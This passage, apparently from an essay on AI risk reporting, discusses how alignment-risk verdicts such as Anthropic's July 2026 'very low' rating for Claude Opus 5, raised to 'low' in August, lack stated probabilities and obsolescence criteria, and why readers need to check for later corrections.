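This version is more reassuring about most of the scenarios and more worrying about one. Readers still need to know how often customers use the model in situations like that one, because the test wasn't designed to measure how often they occur.

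In the governance example, Anthropic judged in July 2026 that Opus 5's overall alignment risk was "very low". This judgement came from an internal assessment, not a measurement, and builds on an earlier assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Readers can't tell from "very low" what probability Anthropic had in mind, whether any of its experts disagreed or what would change its judgement.

Staufer and colleagues recommend that reports include obsolescence criteria, meaning the conditions under which a finding would no longer hold. None of the 20 reports they examined had any. Anthropic's verdict soon needed them, because the company raised its estimate the following month. An accurate version would now be:

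In July 2026, Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 to be very low, relying partly on its earlier assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. In August it raised its estimate of alignment risk to low.

Someone who read only the July card would miss the second sentence, so readers also need to check for later risk reports and corrections before relying on a verdict.
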